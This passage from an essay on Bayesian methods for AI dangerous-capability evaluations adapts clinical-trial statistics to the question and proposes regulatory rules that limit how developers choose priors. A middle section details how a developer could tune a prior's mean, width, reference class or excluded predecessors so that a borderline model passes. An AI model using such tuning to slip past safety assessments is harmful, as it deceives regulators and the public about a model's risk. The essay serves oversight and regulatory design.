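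To prevent this, Weru and colleagues suggest using a t-distribution as the broad part of the mixture. In their simulated trials, this capped the false-positive rate when the old and new data differed enormously, whereas with a normal distribution centred on the old data, the rate rose towards 100%. However, the t-distribution gave a slightly higher false-positive rate at moderate differences. The choice hardly matters for a capability threshold, because a model that scores 110 is above 60 with either distribution.

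### Learning from the data how far to trust earlier results

The assessor has to choose the weights of a mixture prior in advance, but with a hierarchical prior they estimate the variation between data sets instead. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the old and new studies have different true values, all drawn from one normal distribution. The more the old studies disagree, the larger the estimated spread of that distribution and the wider the prior for the new study.

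The t-distribution applied earlier to the steps between OpenAI's releases is a simple case, because a t-distribution is an average of normal distributions with different widths.

When there are only a few older data sets, they provide little evidence about the spread, so the result depends on the prior for the spread. Chen and colleagues advise giving the most attention to this prior's settings because they control most of the borrowing (the influence of old results on the new estimate).

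The same problem affects γ, the discount in a power prior. Instead of fixing γ, an assessor can give it a prior and estimate it from the data. Wang and colleagues call the choice of that prior an open problem, and note that vague priors can discount the old results too much even when the old and new results agree.

Comparing one old score with one new score gives a single observation about γ, however many tasks the evaluation contains. Suppose every value of γ was equally likely beforehand, so that its average was 0.50, and both scores are accurate to 4 points. The predicted score for the new model is its predecessor's score plus the expected improvement. If the new score matches this prediction exactly, the average rises only to 0.58, and even an error-free evaluation of the new model could not raise it above 0.60. If the new score is 16 points from the prediction, nearly three standard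 deviations, the average falls to about 0.30.

Weru and colleagues cite a proof by Neuenschwander and colleagues that putting a prior on a mixture's weight leads to the same conclusions about the quantity of interest as fixing the weight at that prior's average. An assessor who treats every weight as equally likely has therefore in effect chosen a weight of 50%, which gives an exceedance probability of 84% for a score of 66.

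### What the clinical studies found

These methods work well when the old and new data agree. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) simulated a trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and older control data equivalent to another 100 patients in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*. Without the older data, the trial had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. Adding the older data through an evenly weighted mixture prior raised the chance of detecting the effect to 80% when the older data matched the new controls exactly.

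When the new and old controls differed by up to five standard deviations of a patient's result, the false-positive rate peaked at about 17%, at a moderate difference. A moderate difference biases the result but is too small to trigger the discount on the old data, whereas a tiny difference does no harm and a larger one makes the mixture discard the old data. At extreme differences, the broad part of the prior itself biased the result and the rate rose again, reaching 99% when the new controls were 50 standard deviations above the old. Using a much wider broad part and a lower starting weight on the old data cut the 99% rate to about 6% and left the 17% peak and the gain in power almost unchanged. Averaged over the differences that were plausible under the informed prior, the rate was only about 4% in both versions, so this average, like the global consumer's risk, can hide a much higher risk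 in particular cases.

Weru and colleagues examined a smaller trial, with 20 patients in each group and older data from 15 controls. Its false-positive rate was 2.5% without the old data. The benefit of borrowing depended on how large a difference from the old controls they allowed for:

| Largest difference allowed, in standard deviations of a patient's result | Highest false-positive rate | Largest gain in power |
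|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 9.8 points |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 7.2 points |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.8 points |

The last column compares the trial with one that ignores the old data but is allowed the same false positive rate. If the old data could be wrong by any amount, borrowing never did better in this comparison. The gain therefore depends on outside knowledge that the old data cannot be far wrong.

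In two case studies on real data, Ohigashi and colleagues found that methods giving broadly similar estimates of the treatment effect differed in how much they borrowed and from which older trials. They recommend reporting the amount of borrowing next to the estimate. An AI developer could do the same by writing "75%, with 43% of the weight on the broad prior", so readers could see that the informed prior had predicted the score badly.

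### From groups of patients to one AI model

The same arithmetic applies to an evaluation of one model on 20 tasks, which resembles a control group of 20 patients if the tasks are independent.

The finding about moderate differences also applies here, and it limits how much a mixture can change a verdict, because scores near the pass mark usually conflict only mildly with the prior. Under a 5% limit, adding the broad part to the standard prior centred on 50 lowers the pass mark only from 56.5 to 56.0. A robust prior still has to be built correctly. For a score of 57, the mixture gives a probability of only 8%, whereas the prior that allowed for the steady improvement of earlier models gave 28%.

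The larger difference from medicine is that an AI evaluation can itself be wrong. In these trials, the old patients may be unlike the new ones, but the statistician trusts the new measurements, so it makes sense to discard the old data when the two conflict. When an AI evaluation is wrong, the mixture moves the result in the wrong direction. If leaked test items caused the score of 66, the mixture still raises the exceedance probability from 63% to 75%. With the prior centred on 62, if broken tools caused the score of 46, the mixture lowers the probability from 0.3% to 0.2%. The mixture is therefore suitable only when the assessor has ruled out a faulty score and still doubts the prior.

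Statisticians can also learn from many comparable past trials how often old data mislead. An AI assessor has fewer past cases, so they can set the broad part's starting weight only roughly. Of OpenAI's six steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, only the last departed strongly from the pattern, a rate of about 17%, which is close to the 20% used here. But six steps are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 58%, and varying the starting weight over that range moves the exceedance probability for a score of 66 between 66% and 86%.

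### When the broad prior is too broad

Setting the broad part's width is harder than it looks. An assessor who wants it to be as neutral as possible may make it extremely wide, which has the opposite effect. A very wide distribution spreads its probability so thinly that it gives almost none to any particular score. The informed part then seems to have predicted the score better, even if it predicted it terribly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. The table shows the exceedance probability for a score of 66 when the broad part always starts with 20% of the weight:

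| Standard deviation of the broad part | Informed prior with standard deviation 6 | Informed prior with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No broad part | 63% | 0.007% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 100 | 68% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.6% |

In the last column, a model that scored six points above the threshold would pass under a 5% limit because its assessor had made the broad prior too wide. Nobody would choose a width of 100,000 points on a scale where models score around 50, but some analysts use nearly flat distributions by default. The problem is smaller for success rates, because the uniform distribution is an accepted choice for them. Weru and colleagues note that normal distributions have no equally accepted default.

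Ratta and colleagues trace the paradox to choosing the weight without regard to the width. If Ω is the starting odds of the informed part against the broad part (4 to 1 in the example) and R is the ratio of their predictive standard deviations (20.4 / 7.2 = 2.8), then for a very broad second part:

final odds of informed part ≈ Ω × R × exp(−d² / 2v²)

Here d is the distance between the score and the informed prior's mean, and v is the informed part's predictive standard deviation. The paper prints the first factor as Ω divided by R, but its worked value of 5.83 requires multiplying them. Widening the broad part increases R, so the assessor has to lower Ω to compensate.

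In the example, Ω × R is 11.3. Keeping that value when the broad part has a standard deviation of 1,000 requires lowering the informed part's starting weight from 80% to 7.5%. The exceedance probability for a score of 66 is then 78%, close to the original 75%. This makes the starting weight hard to interpret. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the broad part's weight as the probability of a conflict, but under that interpretation the same analysis could assume either a 20% or a 92.5% chance of conflict. Ratta and colleagues' view that the weight only expresses confidence in one component relative to the other fits the mathematics better.

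They suggest instead asking experts how far the new result would have to be from the old ones before the experts thought the old data equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant. The statistician makes the broad part of the prior very wide and works out the starting weight from the answer. If an assessor answers 17 points, a score of 67, the probability that the AI model exceeds the threshold is 76% for a score of 66 and 8% for a score of 57. An answer of 12 points gives 86% and 11%. Experts can understand this question and answer it before the evaluation, but two reasonable answers can still put the probability for a score of 57 on different sides of a 10% limit.

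## How an assessor could tune the verdict through the prior

An assessor who uses a mixture prior still has to choose its centre, widths and starting weights. These choices do little harm if the assessor only wants the right answer. But the assessor is often the developer, which also runs the evaluation, supplies the score and picks the reference class. The developer gains from a finding that the model is below the threshold, because such a model needs fewer safeguards and can reach the market sooner. A critic could therefore say that the Bayesian method lets a developer decide on the verdict first and then find a prior that produces it. The published probability would look like a measurement but mostly reflect what the developer wanted.

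*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies mechanism design, the study of rules for people who act in their own interest, to AI regulation, and treats the model provider as the self-interested party. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes a conflict of interest "that no methodological reform resolves".

### What small changes to the prior can do

The model that scored 57 narrowly fails a 5% limit when the prior is centred on 50. The table keeps the evaluation's uncertainty at 4 points and shows how the result changes with the prior's mean and standard deviation.

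| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Exceedance probability for a score of 57 | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 6.1% | 56.5 |
| 49 | 6 | 5.04% | 57.0 |
| 48.9 | 6 | 4.9% | 57.03 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.7% | 57.2 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.09% | 66.8 |
| 33 | 6 | 0.09% | 64.1 |

Lowering the prior mean from 50 to 48.9 is enough to turn the fail into a pass. The prior is based on the scores of four predecessors, which average 50 with a standard error of 2.6 points, so they fit a mean of 48.9 almost as well.

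Changing the standard deviation affects the verdict more than changing the mean. Halving it from 6 to 3 cuts the probability to about 0.1%. To get the same result by changing only the mean, the developer would have to lower it to 33, far below the weakest predecessor's score of 44, and any reader would notice. A standard deviation of 3 just looks like careful work. Yet under that prior, a model that scored 66 would pass, even though it had a 63% chance of exceeding the threshold under the original prior.

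A predictive check gives only partial protection. With the prior of 50 and 3, a score of 57 is 1.4 predictive standard deviations from the expected score, and at the 5% level the check would flag it only if it were above 59.8. The developer could therefore pass nearly every model that scores below 60, much as if it had compared scores with the threshold.

An assessor who wanted to block a model could adjust the prior in the same ways. A model that scores 53 passes with a flat prior but fails with the prior centred on 62.

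The width of a prior can also decide the result of an ordinary hypothesis test. In an example from *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025), the verdict changes at a prior standard deviation of 0.99. An analyst who chooses 1.5 concludes that the data favour "no effect", while one who chooses a value below 0.99 concludes the opposite from the same data. Widening the prior favours "no effect" in that setting, so a reader can't assume that a wide prior is cautious.

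A prior can even remove the need for a test. Kaur considers evaluations in which a model responds to harmful prompts without ever misbehaving, and asks how many of these clean results would justify release. The results must reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of L × O, where O is the prior odds and L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose L is 100, and an unsafe model misbehaves on 1% of prompts while a safe one misbehaves on 0.5%. If the prior odds that the model is unsafe are even, the developer needs 915 clean results. With odds of 1 to 10 it needs 458, and with odds of 1 to 50 it needs 138. A developer that claimed odds of 1 to 100 could release the model without running any prompts.

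### Working back from the verdict

A critic can use the same arithmetic to work back from a conclusion to the prior someone would need to reach it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this method, called reverse-Bayes analysis, in 1950, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) includes his example. Suppose a person who claims extra-sensory perception guesses 20 random digits in a row correctly. Chance alone would produce this once in 10²⁰ attempts. Anyone who still thinks the ability probably doesn't exist must have started with odds below 1 to 10²⁰, and a critic can ask them to defend those odds. After three correct guesses, starting odds below 1 to 1,000 are enough to stay sceptical.

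Sceptics and believers who would never agree on a prior in advance can still agree on this calculation. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) adds that people are often more certain of what conclusion would convince them than of their prior.

For the AI model, the critic looks for the break-even mean, the highest prior mean with which a score of 57 still passes. With a prior standard deviation of 6, the calculation has three steps:

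1. The posterior standard deviation is 3.33 points, whatever the prior mean.
2. For an exceedance probability of 5%, the posterior mean must lie 1.645 of these standard deviations below 60. That gives 60 − 1.645 × 3.33 = 54.53.
3. Solving the formula for the posterior mean gives the prior mean that leads there:

break-even mean = posterior mean + (u₀² / u²) × (posterior mean − score)

With the figures from the example, this is 54.53 + 2.25 × (54.53 − 57) = 48.96. Held and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of precision, the inverse of the variance. Repeating the calculation for other widths gives:

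| Prior standard deviation | Break-even mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 51.5 |
| 6 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 34.5 |

The last predecessor scored 56, and each release had improved on the one before by 4 points. Every mean in the table is below 56. To pass the new model, a reader would have to expect it to be weaker than the model it replaces, or claim to know its capability to within less than 3 points before testing it. That makes the pass hard to defend, even though a prior of 48.9 looked harmless next to one of 50.

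A critic can also recover a prior that the developer did not publish. If the developer reports a score of 57 with an uncertainty of 4 and a posterior of 54.8 with an uncertainty of 3.3, the prior must have had a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 6. Held and colleagues use the equations in a similar way to remove each of seven trials of steroids for COVID-19 in turn from the pooled result and see whether it conflicts with the other six.

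Some statisticians object that reverse-Bayes analysis encourages cheating, because an analyst can use it to choose a prior that gives the desired answer. Held and colleagues reply that this does not follow, since the analyst still has to show that the prior is plausible. For a capability threshold, it matters who has to show this. A developer is cheating if it finds the break-even mean privately and then looks for a reference class to match it, whereas publishing the break-even mean lets critics challenge it.

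### Choices that readers rarely see

A developer can also change the prior without directly setting its mean or width. Changing the starting year of METR's trend moved the chance of crossing a 40-hour threshold from 15% to 88%, and changing the reference class moved GPT-6 Astra's chance of scoring above 165 from 5% to 77%. Each choice looks technical and is defensible.

Dropping an outlier can be enough to change the verdict. Suppose the developer excludes the predecessor that scored 56, arguing that its design was unusual. Applying the original method to the other three scores, 44, 48 and 52, gives a prior with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 5.2. The new model's probability of exceeding the threshold then falls from 6% to about 2%, and the model passes.

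The scale used for extrapolation matters as well. If a developer's last four models had time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, a straight line fitted to the hours predicts 9.5 hours for the next model, while a line fitted to their logarithms predicts 16.

The developer has the most freedom to tune the verdict if it writes the prior after seeing the score. Suppose five reasonable reference classes give prior means scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the five will on average be about 46.5, and a prior with that mean gives a 3% probability that the model exceeds the threshold. The developer can then publish that prior, describe its reference class honestly, and never mention the other four.

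### Who holds the information

Limiting these choices would be easier if outsiders could build the prior themselves, but even in industry they often can't. *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (Puydarrieux, Pou et al., 2019) explains French guidance on the metrologists' method and lists sources of priors. A manufacturer has its production line's control charts, and a calibration laboratory has an instrument's past results. But a laboratory that inspects incoming goods gets the expected value from the supplier whose goods it is checking.

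Puydarrieux and colleagues give an example in which the prior mean is 50 and the measured value is 57, with standard deviations of 9 and 5. The posterior mean is 55.3, and they recommend basing the decision on it instead of the measured value. If the item's value had to lie between 45 and 55, the item would fail. If the supplier had given an expected value of 48 instead of 50, the posterior mean would be 54.9 and the item would pass.

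AI developers have a similar advantage because they know how much compute they used and how versions of the model saved during training (checkpoints) performed on internal tests. METR relied on some of this information without verifying it when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Requiring a developer to write down its prior before the official evaluation is a weaker safeguard when the developer has tested checkpoints throughout training. It then roughly knows the final score in advance and could still fit the prior to it.

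A developer can also choose what to disclose. Suppose outsiders think a new model is equally likely to be a modest update, with the prior centred on 50, or a much larger successor, with the prior centred on 62. If the developer keeps its compute secret and outsiders average over both cases, a score of 57 gives an exceedance probability of 21%. But developers of modest updates have an incentive to disclose their compute. If they always do, silence means that the model is the larger kind, and the probability is 33%. An assessor who treats silence as neutral therefore gives developers of larger models a reason to keep their compute secret.

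Recent proposals for AI give more detail on what should go into a prior than on who should set it. Kaur's reporting template for safety tests requires the prior odds and the loss ratio but does not specify who chooses them. The laboratory presumably would, since it should already hold the data needed to complete the template.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI product while people use it and continually updates its estimates of the risk from the product's data, hardware and model. Each estimate starts with a prior. The prior for a dataset might reflect where the data came from and how much harmful material it contains. Banerjee and Raju compare setting the priors to the work of a film rating board. Such a board is separate from the studio, but they name no equivalent separate body when they describe the priors. They advise using domain knowledge,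 or wide priors where that knowledge is weak, and concede that building informative priors for complex AI systems is still an open research problem. They have not yet tested the system experimentally.

### Discretion without a prior

Defenders of the method can point out that a bare comparison can be tuned too, since the pass mark and the test procedure are both choices. Kaur notes that the measured harm rate changes with the prompting procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling, even when the model stays the same. In the running example, lowering the score by one point has the same effect on the posterior as lowering the prior mean by 2.25 points, so a developer could get its pass by testing the model slightly less well and scoring 56.5 instead of 57.

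This shows that removing the prior would not remove the problem. But the prior still adds to it, because a developer that uses one can influence the result through the prior as well as by weakening its prompts.

The objection is also a weak argument for simple acceptance. Under that rule, a developer could pass a model that scores 57 without tuning anything, because 57 is below 60. A fixed margin is the better alternative, because the flat-prior pass mark of 53.4 fails the model and leaves the developer no prior to adjust. An informed prior has to be accurate enough to justify giving up that protection.

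Defenders can reply that a flat prior is itself an assumption. It treats a capability of 300 as no less plausible than one of 57, which nobody believes, and what counts as flat depends on the scale. Suppose an evaluation puts a model's time horizon at 12 hours, accurate to within a factor of two (one standard deviation), and the threshold is 40 hours. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the horizon gives a 4% probability that the model exceeds the threshold, while a prior that is flat in hours gives 15%. If the limit on that probability is 5%, the model passes only under the first prior, though both could be called neutral.

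The choice of prior also affects the results of pass/fail tests. For the model that solved none of 20 tasks, the uniform prior gave an 11% probability of exceeding a 10% success rate. Beta(0.5,0.5), another common default, gives about 4%.

So a flat prior isn't neutral. But if a regulator fixes the scale and the prior for every developer in advance, nobody can adjust them for a particular model. The result may still be inaccurate, but the developer can't choose the direction of the error. The case for an informed prior therefore has to be that it is more accurate than a flat one.

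### What inspection and better data can fix

If an assessor states the prior, outsiders can at least examine it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend that assessors describe the knowledge behind each probability and rate it as strong, moderate or weak. They think an open assessment based on poor data can be better than one based on good data with hidden assumptions. Such openness is still uncommon. In the studies of AI hiring tools that they reviewed, three quarters of the results included no estimate of variability.

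Inspecting the prior catches large distortions better than small ones. A reader who sees the four predecessors' scores can reject a prior mean of 33, and can ask why the prior's standard deviation is 3 when those scores vary more than that. But no reader could show that a mean of 48.9 is wrong and 50 is right. Inspection also fails when the prior depends on compute figures or internal tests that the developer keeps secret.

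The remaining reply is that strong data overwhelm the prior. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain stability conditions, two assessors with different priors who continually monitor the same behaviour will come to agree. If each new observation removes a tenth of their remaining disagreement, less than 1% of it is left after 50 observations. Banerjee and Raju warn that the conditions can fail and advise testing how sensitive the results are to the starting prior. A release decision also comes before most of the behaviour has been observed, so the data have had little chance to outweigh the priors.

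In a single evaluation, the reply holds when the test is precise and the score is far enough from the threshold. If the uncertainty were 1 point instead of 4, and the prior's standard deviation were 6, a score of 57 would pass with any prior mean up to 108. The reply fails when a model is near the threshold and the evaluation has few tasks. The next table shows how many tasks a model may solve and still pass, with a threshold of 50% and a 5% limit. Each of the three informed priors counts as much as ten tasks.

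| Prior | Out of 20 tasks | Out of 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 6 (30%) | 88 (44%) |
| Beta(3,7) | 7 (35%) | 90 (45%) |
| Beta(2,8) | 8 (40%) | 91 (45.5%) |
| Beta(1,9) | 9 (45%) | 92 (46%) |

With 20 tasks, the pass mark ranges from 30% to 45%, depending on the prior. The model that solved 8 tasks fails with Beta(3,7), which gives a 6.8% probability that it exceeds the threshold, and passes with Beta(2,8), which gives 3.1%. Beta(2,8) differs from Beta(3,7) only in counting one of ten imaginary earlier tasks as failed instead of solved. With 200 tasks, the choice of prior changes the verdict only for models that solve between 89 and 92.

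Many dangerous-capability tests are closer to the 20-task case on the tasks that matter most. The METR and AISI suites, for example, each contained only five or six very long tasks.

Assessing rare failures requires far larger tests. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without misbehavior multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. An assessor who began at 50% would end at 44%, and one who began at 10% would end at 8%.

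## Rules that limit the choice of prior

A regulator that accepts Bayesian assessments can restrict how developers choose the prior. Several of the rules it could use come from medicine and software engineering where, as with AI, the party that supplies the prior often gains from a favourable result. Each rule has a drawback, usually that a larger number of harmless models fail.

### Fixing the prior before the test

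The simplest rule requires the developer to publish its prior before the evaluation, along with the reference class, the method for turning earlier results into a prior, and the limit on the exceedance probability. In the running example, the developer would have committed to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. A score of 57 then gives an exceedance probability of 6.1%, which is above a 5% limit, and the developer can no longer lower the mean to 48.9 to meet that limit.

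This rule doesn't stop a developer from picking the most favourable reference class in advance. A regulator could require the developer to list every class it considered and average them. The developer could publish the prior before training begins so that checkpoint results can't shape it, but the prior then couldn't reflect anything the developer learned later, such as that a new training method works unusually well. A workable version would allow dated amendments and require the developer to report results under both the original and amended priors.

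### A default prior set by the regulator

A regulator could instead set one prior, or one formula for the prior, for all developers. The simplest default is a flat prior, which gives a 23% probability that a model scoring 57 exceeds the threshold. A more informative default might be centred on the score of the developer's last model, here 56, with a standard deviation of 8. That lowers the probability to 19% and gives a pass mark of 53.6.

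However, the default gives different models the same prior. The modest update and the much larger successor, whose own priors gave 6% and 33%, would both get 19% if their predecessors had the same score. That is too strict for the safer model and too lenient for the more dangerous one. The regulator would also have to revise the default as the field advances, and if the formula is based on the last model, developers would have a reason to argue about which model that is.

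### A cap on the prior's weight

A cap on the prior's weight limits how much the prior can be narrowed, which was the most effective way to tune the verdict. The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) measures this weight as the number of extra patients that would have improved the result's precision as much as the prior did. If that number is larger than the number of patients in the trial, the prior may be too informative.

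On the capability scale, this corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation below 4 points, which counts more than the evaluation. The table shows the results if the developer keeps a mean of 50 and uses the narrowest prior that each cap allows.

| Largest weight allowed, in evaluations | Narrowest standard deviation | Prior probability of being below 60 | Exceedance probability for a score of 57 | Highest score that passes at 5% |
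|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3 | 99.96% | 0.09% | 66.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 60.7 |
| 0.44 | 6 | 95.2% | 6.1% | 56.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 89% | 11% | 55.1 |
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 79% | 17% | 54.1 |

A cap of 1 is too loose here, since a model could score above the threshold and still pass. A cap of 0.25 works much better. The developer could still get a pass for a score of 57, but only by setting the prior mean below 42.6, which is lower than the weakest predecessor's score of 44. However, with this cap, a developer with good evidence about its model can use only part of that evidence.

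Golchi and Morita apply a similar cap in *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* (2026). They weight each patient from outside the trial by how closely that patient's characteristics match those of the trial's patients, then drop the poorest matches until the total weight is no larger than the trial's sample size. The weights don't depend on the patients' outcomes. An AI assessor could likewise weight predecessors by how similar they are in size and training method and ignore their scores, though someone would have to decide which features count.

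The FDA's device guidance has another check, which rules out some priors that a cap of 1 allows. Before any new data, the probability that the sponsor's claim is true should be lower than the probability required for success. Otherwise the prior alone would meet the success criterion. With a 5% limit on the exceedance probability, the prior has to give the model less than a 95% chance of being below the threshold. The priors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 fail by a wide margin. The standard prior of the running example also fails, at 95.2%, but increasing its standard deviation from 6 points to 6.1 would be enough to pass.

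For normal distributions, this check guarantees that no model scoring 60 or more can pass at the 5% limit. A score of exactly 60 raises any exceedance probability that began below 50%, so one that began above 5% stays above 5%. This is one of the better rules because it is easy to apply and places little burden on honest developers.

### A sceptical and an optimistic prior

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues proposed analysing clinical trials under more than one prior. A sceptical prior assigns a low probability to a large treatment effect, and an enthusiastic prior assigns a high probability to the treatment working. If the results are convincing even under the sceptical prior, the choice of prior hardly matters. In its 2026 draft guidance for drugs and biological products, the FDA suggests that sceptical priors may be appropriate when closely related drugs have repeatedly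 failed in trials, but notes that such priors have not been standard practice.

For a capability threshold, the sceptic doubts that the model is safe. If the sceptic's prior is centred on 62 and the optimist's on 50, a score of 57 gives the sceptic a 33% probability that the model exceeds the threshold and the optimist 6%. The model fails a 5% limit under both priors, so the two don't need to settle their disagreement. A model passes under both priors if it scores 51.2 or less and fails under both if it scores above 56.5. In between, the verdict depends on the prior, and the regulator could ask for more testing.

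If the optimist's prior is accurate, about a quarter of models will fall in that disputed range. Halving the evaluation's uncertainty to 2 points shrinks the range from 5.3 points to 1.3 and the share of models in it to about 5%, so the rule gives developers a good reason to improve their evaluations. But the rule works only if someone other than the developer chooses the sceptical prior. A developer that chose both priors could pick two that barely differ, such as 50 and 51, and claim that its verdict was robust.

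### Letting the prior only raise the probability

Under a stricter rule, the assessor calculates the exceedance probability with both a flat prior and the informed prior, and reports the higher result. For a score of 57, the reported probability is still 33% with the prior centred on 62, but with the prior centred on 50 it rises from 6% to 23%, the flat-prior result. Developers therefore can't lower the reported probability below the flat-prior result by making the informed prior more favourable.

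These rules also lose the precision that a good prior provides. The one-way rule lowers the pass mark from 56.5 to 53.4. If the prior centred on 50 is correct, this holds back about 135 more models out of every 1,000, of which only about 3 exceed the threshold. The reported probabilities are then also too high, averaging about 11% when just under 5% of the models exceed the threshold.

The rule also discourages disclosure. Evidence that a model is weaker than it looks no longer helps the developer, and evidence that it is stronger can only hurt, so the developer has no reason to volunteer either. The regulator would need the power to demand compute figures and internal test results. Still, if wrongly passing a model could do great harm, requiring some unnecessary safeguards may be reasonable.

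### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Software engineers who assess safety systems have a more flexible form of caution, called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Strigini and colleagues developed it for assessors who can defend a few beliefs about a system but not a whole probability distribution. The assessor states only those beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates the method to robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much conclusions change when the prior or other inputs change.

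Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, claims to know nothing else, and wants to know whether it fails on more than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a better system would have been more likely to pass its tests. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because a much worse system would probably have failed already. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the probability that the system is worse than 1 in 1,000 is at most 0.7%.

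For the AI model, suppose the assessor grants two things before the evaluation: the true capability is certainly at least 50, and there is a 5% chance that it is above 60. To find the worst case for a score of 57:

1. The 95% must lie between 50 and 60. The worst place for it is 50, where a score of 57 is least likely. Relative to a model at 57, the likelihood there is exp(−7² / 32) = 0.216.
2. The worst place for the 5% is just above 60, where the relative likelihood is exp(−3² / 32) = 0.755.
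3. The exceedance probability is 0.05 × 0.755 ÷ (0.05 × 0.755 + 0.95 × 0.216), or about 16%.

The answer depends strongly on the floor:

| Lowest capability the assessor considers possible | Worst-case exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| 52 | 8% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 48 | 33% |
| 45 | 78% |
| 40 | 99.7% |

Lowering the floor allows for a weaker model, yet it greatly raises the worst-case probability that the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 45 would hardly ever score 57, so if the safe part of the prior is at 45, a score of 57 looks like evidence for the dangerous part. Nobody believes in a prior with all its weight at 45 and just above 60. The developer also has an odd incentive to argue that its model can't be weak.

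A low score hardly helps either. With the floor at 50, any score of 55 or less gives exactly 5%, the probability the assessor assumed at the start, because the worst prior then puts one part just below the threshold and the other just above it, where no evaluation can tell them apart. To learn anything from a low score, the assessor must also assume that most of the safe part lies some distance below 60.

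The shutdown system avoids both problems. Its assessor left a gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a more reliable system always makes a clean record more likely, so no prior that fits the assessor's belief can put the 90% anywhere unfavourable. Some AI evaluations are similar. Suppose a model solves none of 20 dangerous tasks, the threshold is a 10% success rate, and the assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is at most 2%. The worst-case probability that the model exceeds the threshold is then about 2%. Conservative inference seems better suited to tests that a model fails completely than to scores near a threshold.

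Assessors can make the result less extreme by stating more beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the prior is described more fully. If the assessor of the AI model accepts only the probabilities that the standard prior gives to five ranges, with boundaries at 44, 50, 56 and 60, the worst case for a score of 57 is 18%. With boundaries every two points from 42 to 68 it is 9%, and with the full prior it is 6%. But a developer could tune each added belief, so protection against tuning falls at the same rate as caution.

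### How the FDA makes sponsors justify a prior

The FDA has dealt with priors chosen by self-interested parties for longer than anyone in AI. In its guidance on medical devices, it asks manufacturers to agree the prior with the agency before a trial starts and warns that changing the prior later may undermine the trial's validity. Manufacturers should base the prior on unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. The FDA finds priors based on data less controversial than those based on expert opinion, and it reruns the manufacturer's calculations from the submitted data and code.

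A manufacturer that uses earlier trials as a prior must also argue that they are exchangeable with the new one. The guidance's practical test is that clinicians should not be able to predict whether the new trial's result will be higher or lower than the earlier ones. The prior centred on 50 fails this test because it ignores the predecessors' steady improvement. The guidance allows a statistical model that removes such predictable differences, as the forecast from release steps does. Using that forecast raised the exceedance probability from 6% to 28%, a larger effect than that of any cap in the table above.

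The FDA's 2026 draft goes further on the selection of evidence. It asks sponsors to set the criteria for including studies before searching for them, list every source they left out, and explain why. An AI developer following it would have to disclose leaving out the predecessor that scored 56. The draft also asks sponsors to report how much the prior influenced the result, whether it conflicted with the data, and what the results would have been under other reasonable priors. In some cases, it advises deciding how much to borrow from earlier trials before looking at their results. That would be hard for AI developers, who already know their earlier models' scores.

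In the draft's example of trials in children, using adult results at full strength would often meet the usual criteria for success, whatever the children's trial found. The FDA therefore keeps the prior centred on the adult result but makes it wider, leaving the exact width to case-by-case judgement. The FDA's demands work partly because it can see the data and refuse approval. An AI regulator without those powers could adopt the same requirements, but they would impose much less discipline on the choice of prior.

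### Long-run error rates

Regulators can also ignore the prior and limit how often the whole procedure makes a mistake. Drug trials usually limit the type I error rate, the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective, to at most 2.5%. The counterpart here is the chance of passing a model whose true capability is exactly 60.

With a flat prior and a 5% limit, the pass mark is 53.4, and a model at 60 passes 5% of the time. The prior centred on 50 raises the pass mark to 56.5 and this error rate to 19%. If the regulator insists on 5% whatever the prior, the developer has to return the pass mark to 53.4, and the prior then has no effect on the verdict. Strict control of this error cancels the benefit of borrowing, because a favourable prior helps only by passing models that the data alone would not pass, and some of those will be at the threshold.

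In its device guidance, the FDA asks for the type I error rate but may accept a higher one when it trusts the prior information. Its 2026 draft offers a choice of approaches. Calibrating to the type I error rate may suit trials that use Bayesian methods for purposes other than including earlier evidence, such as changing the trial's design partway through. When the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, regulators can interpret the posterior probability directly.

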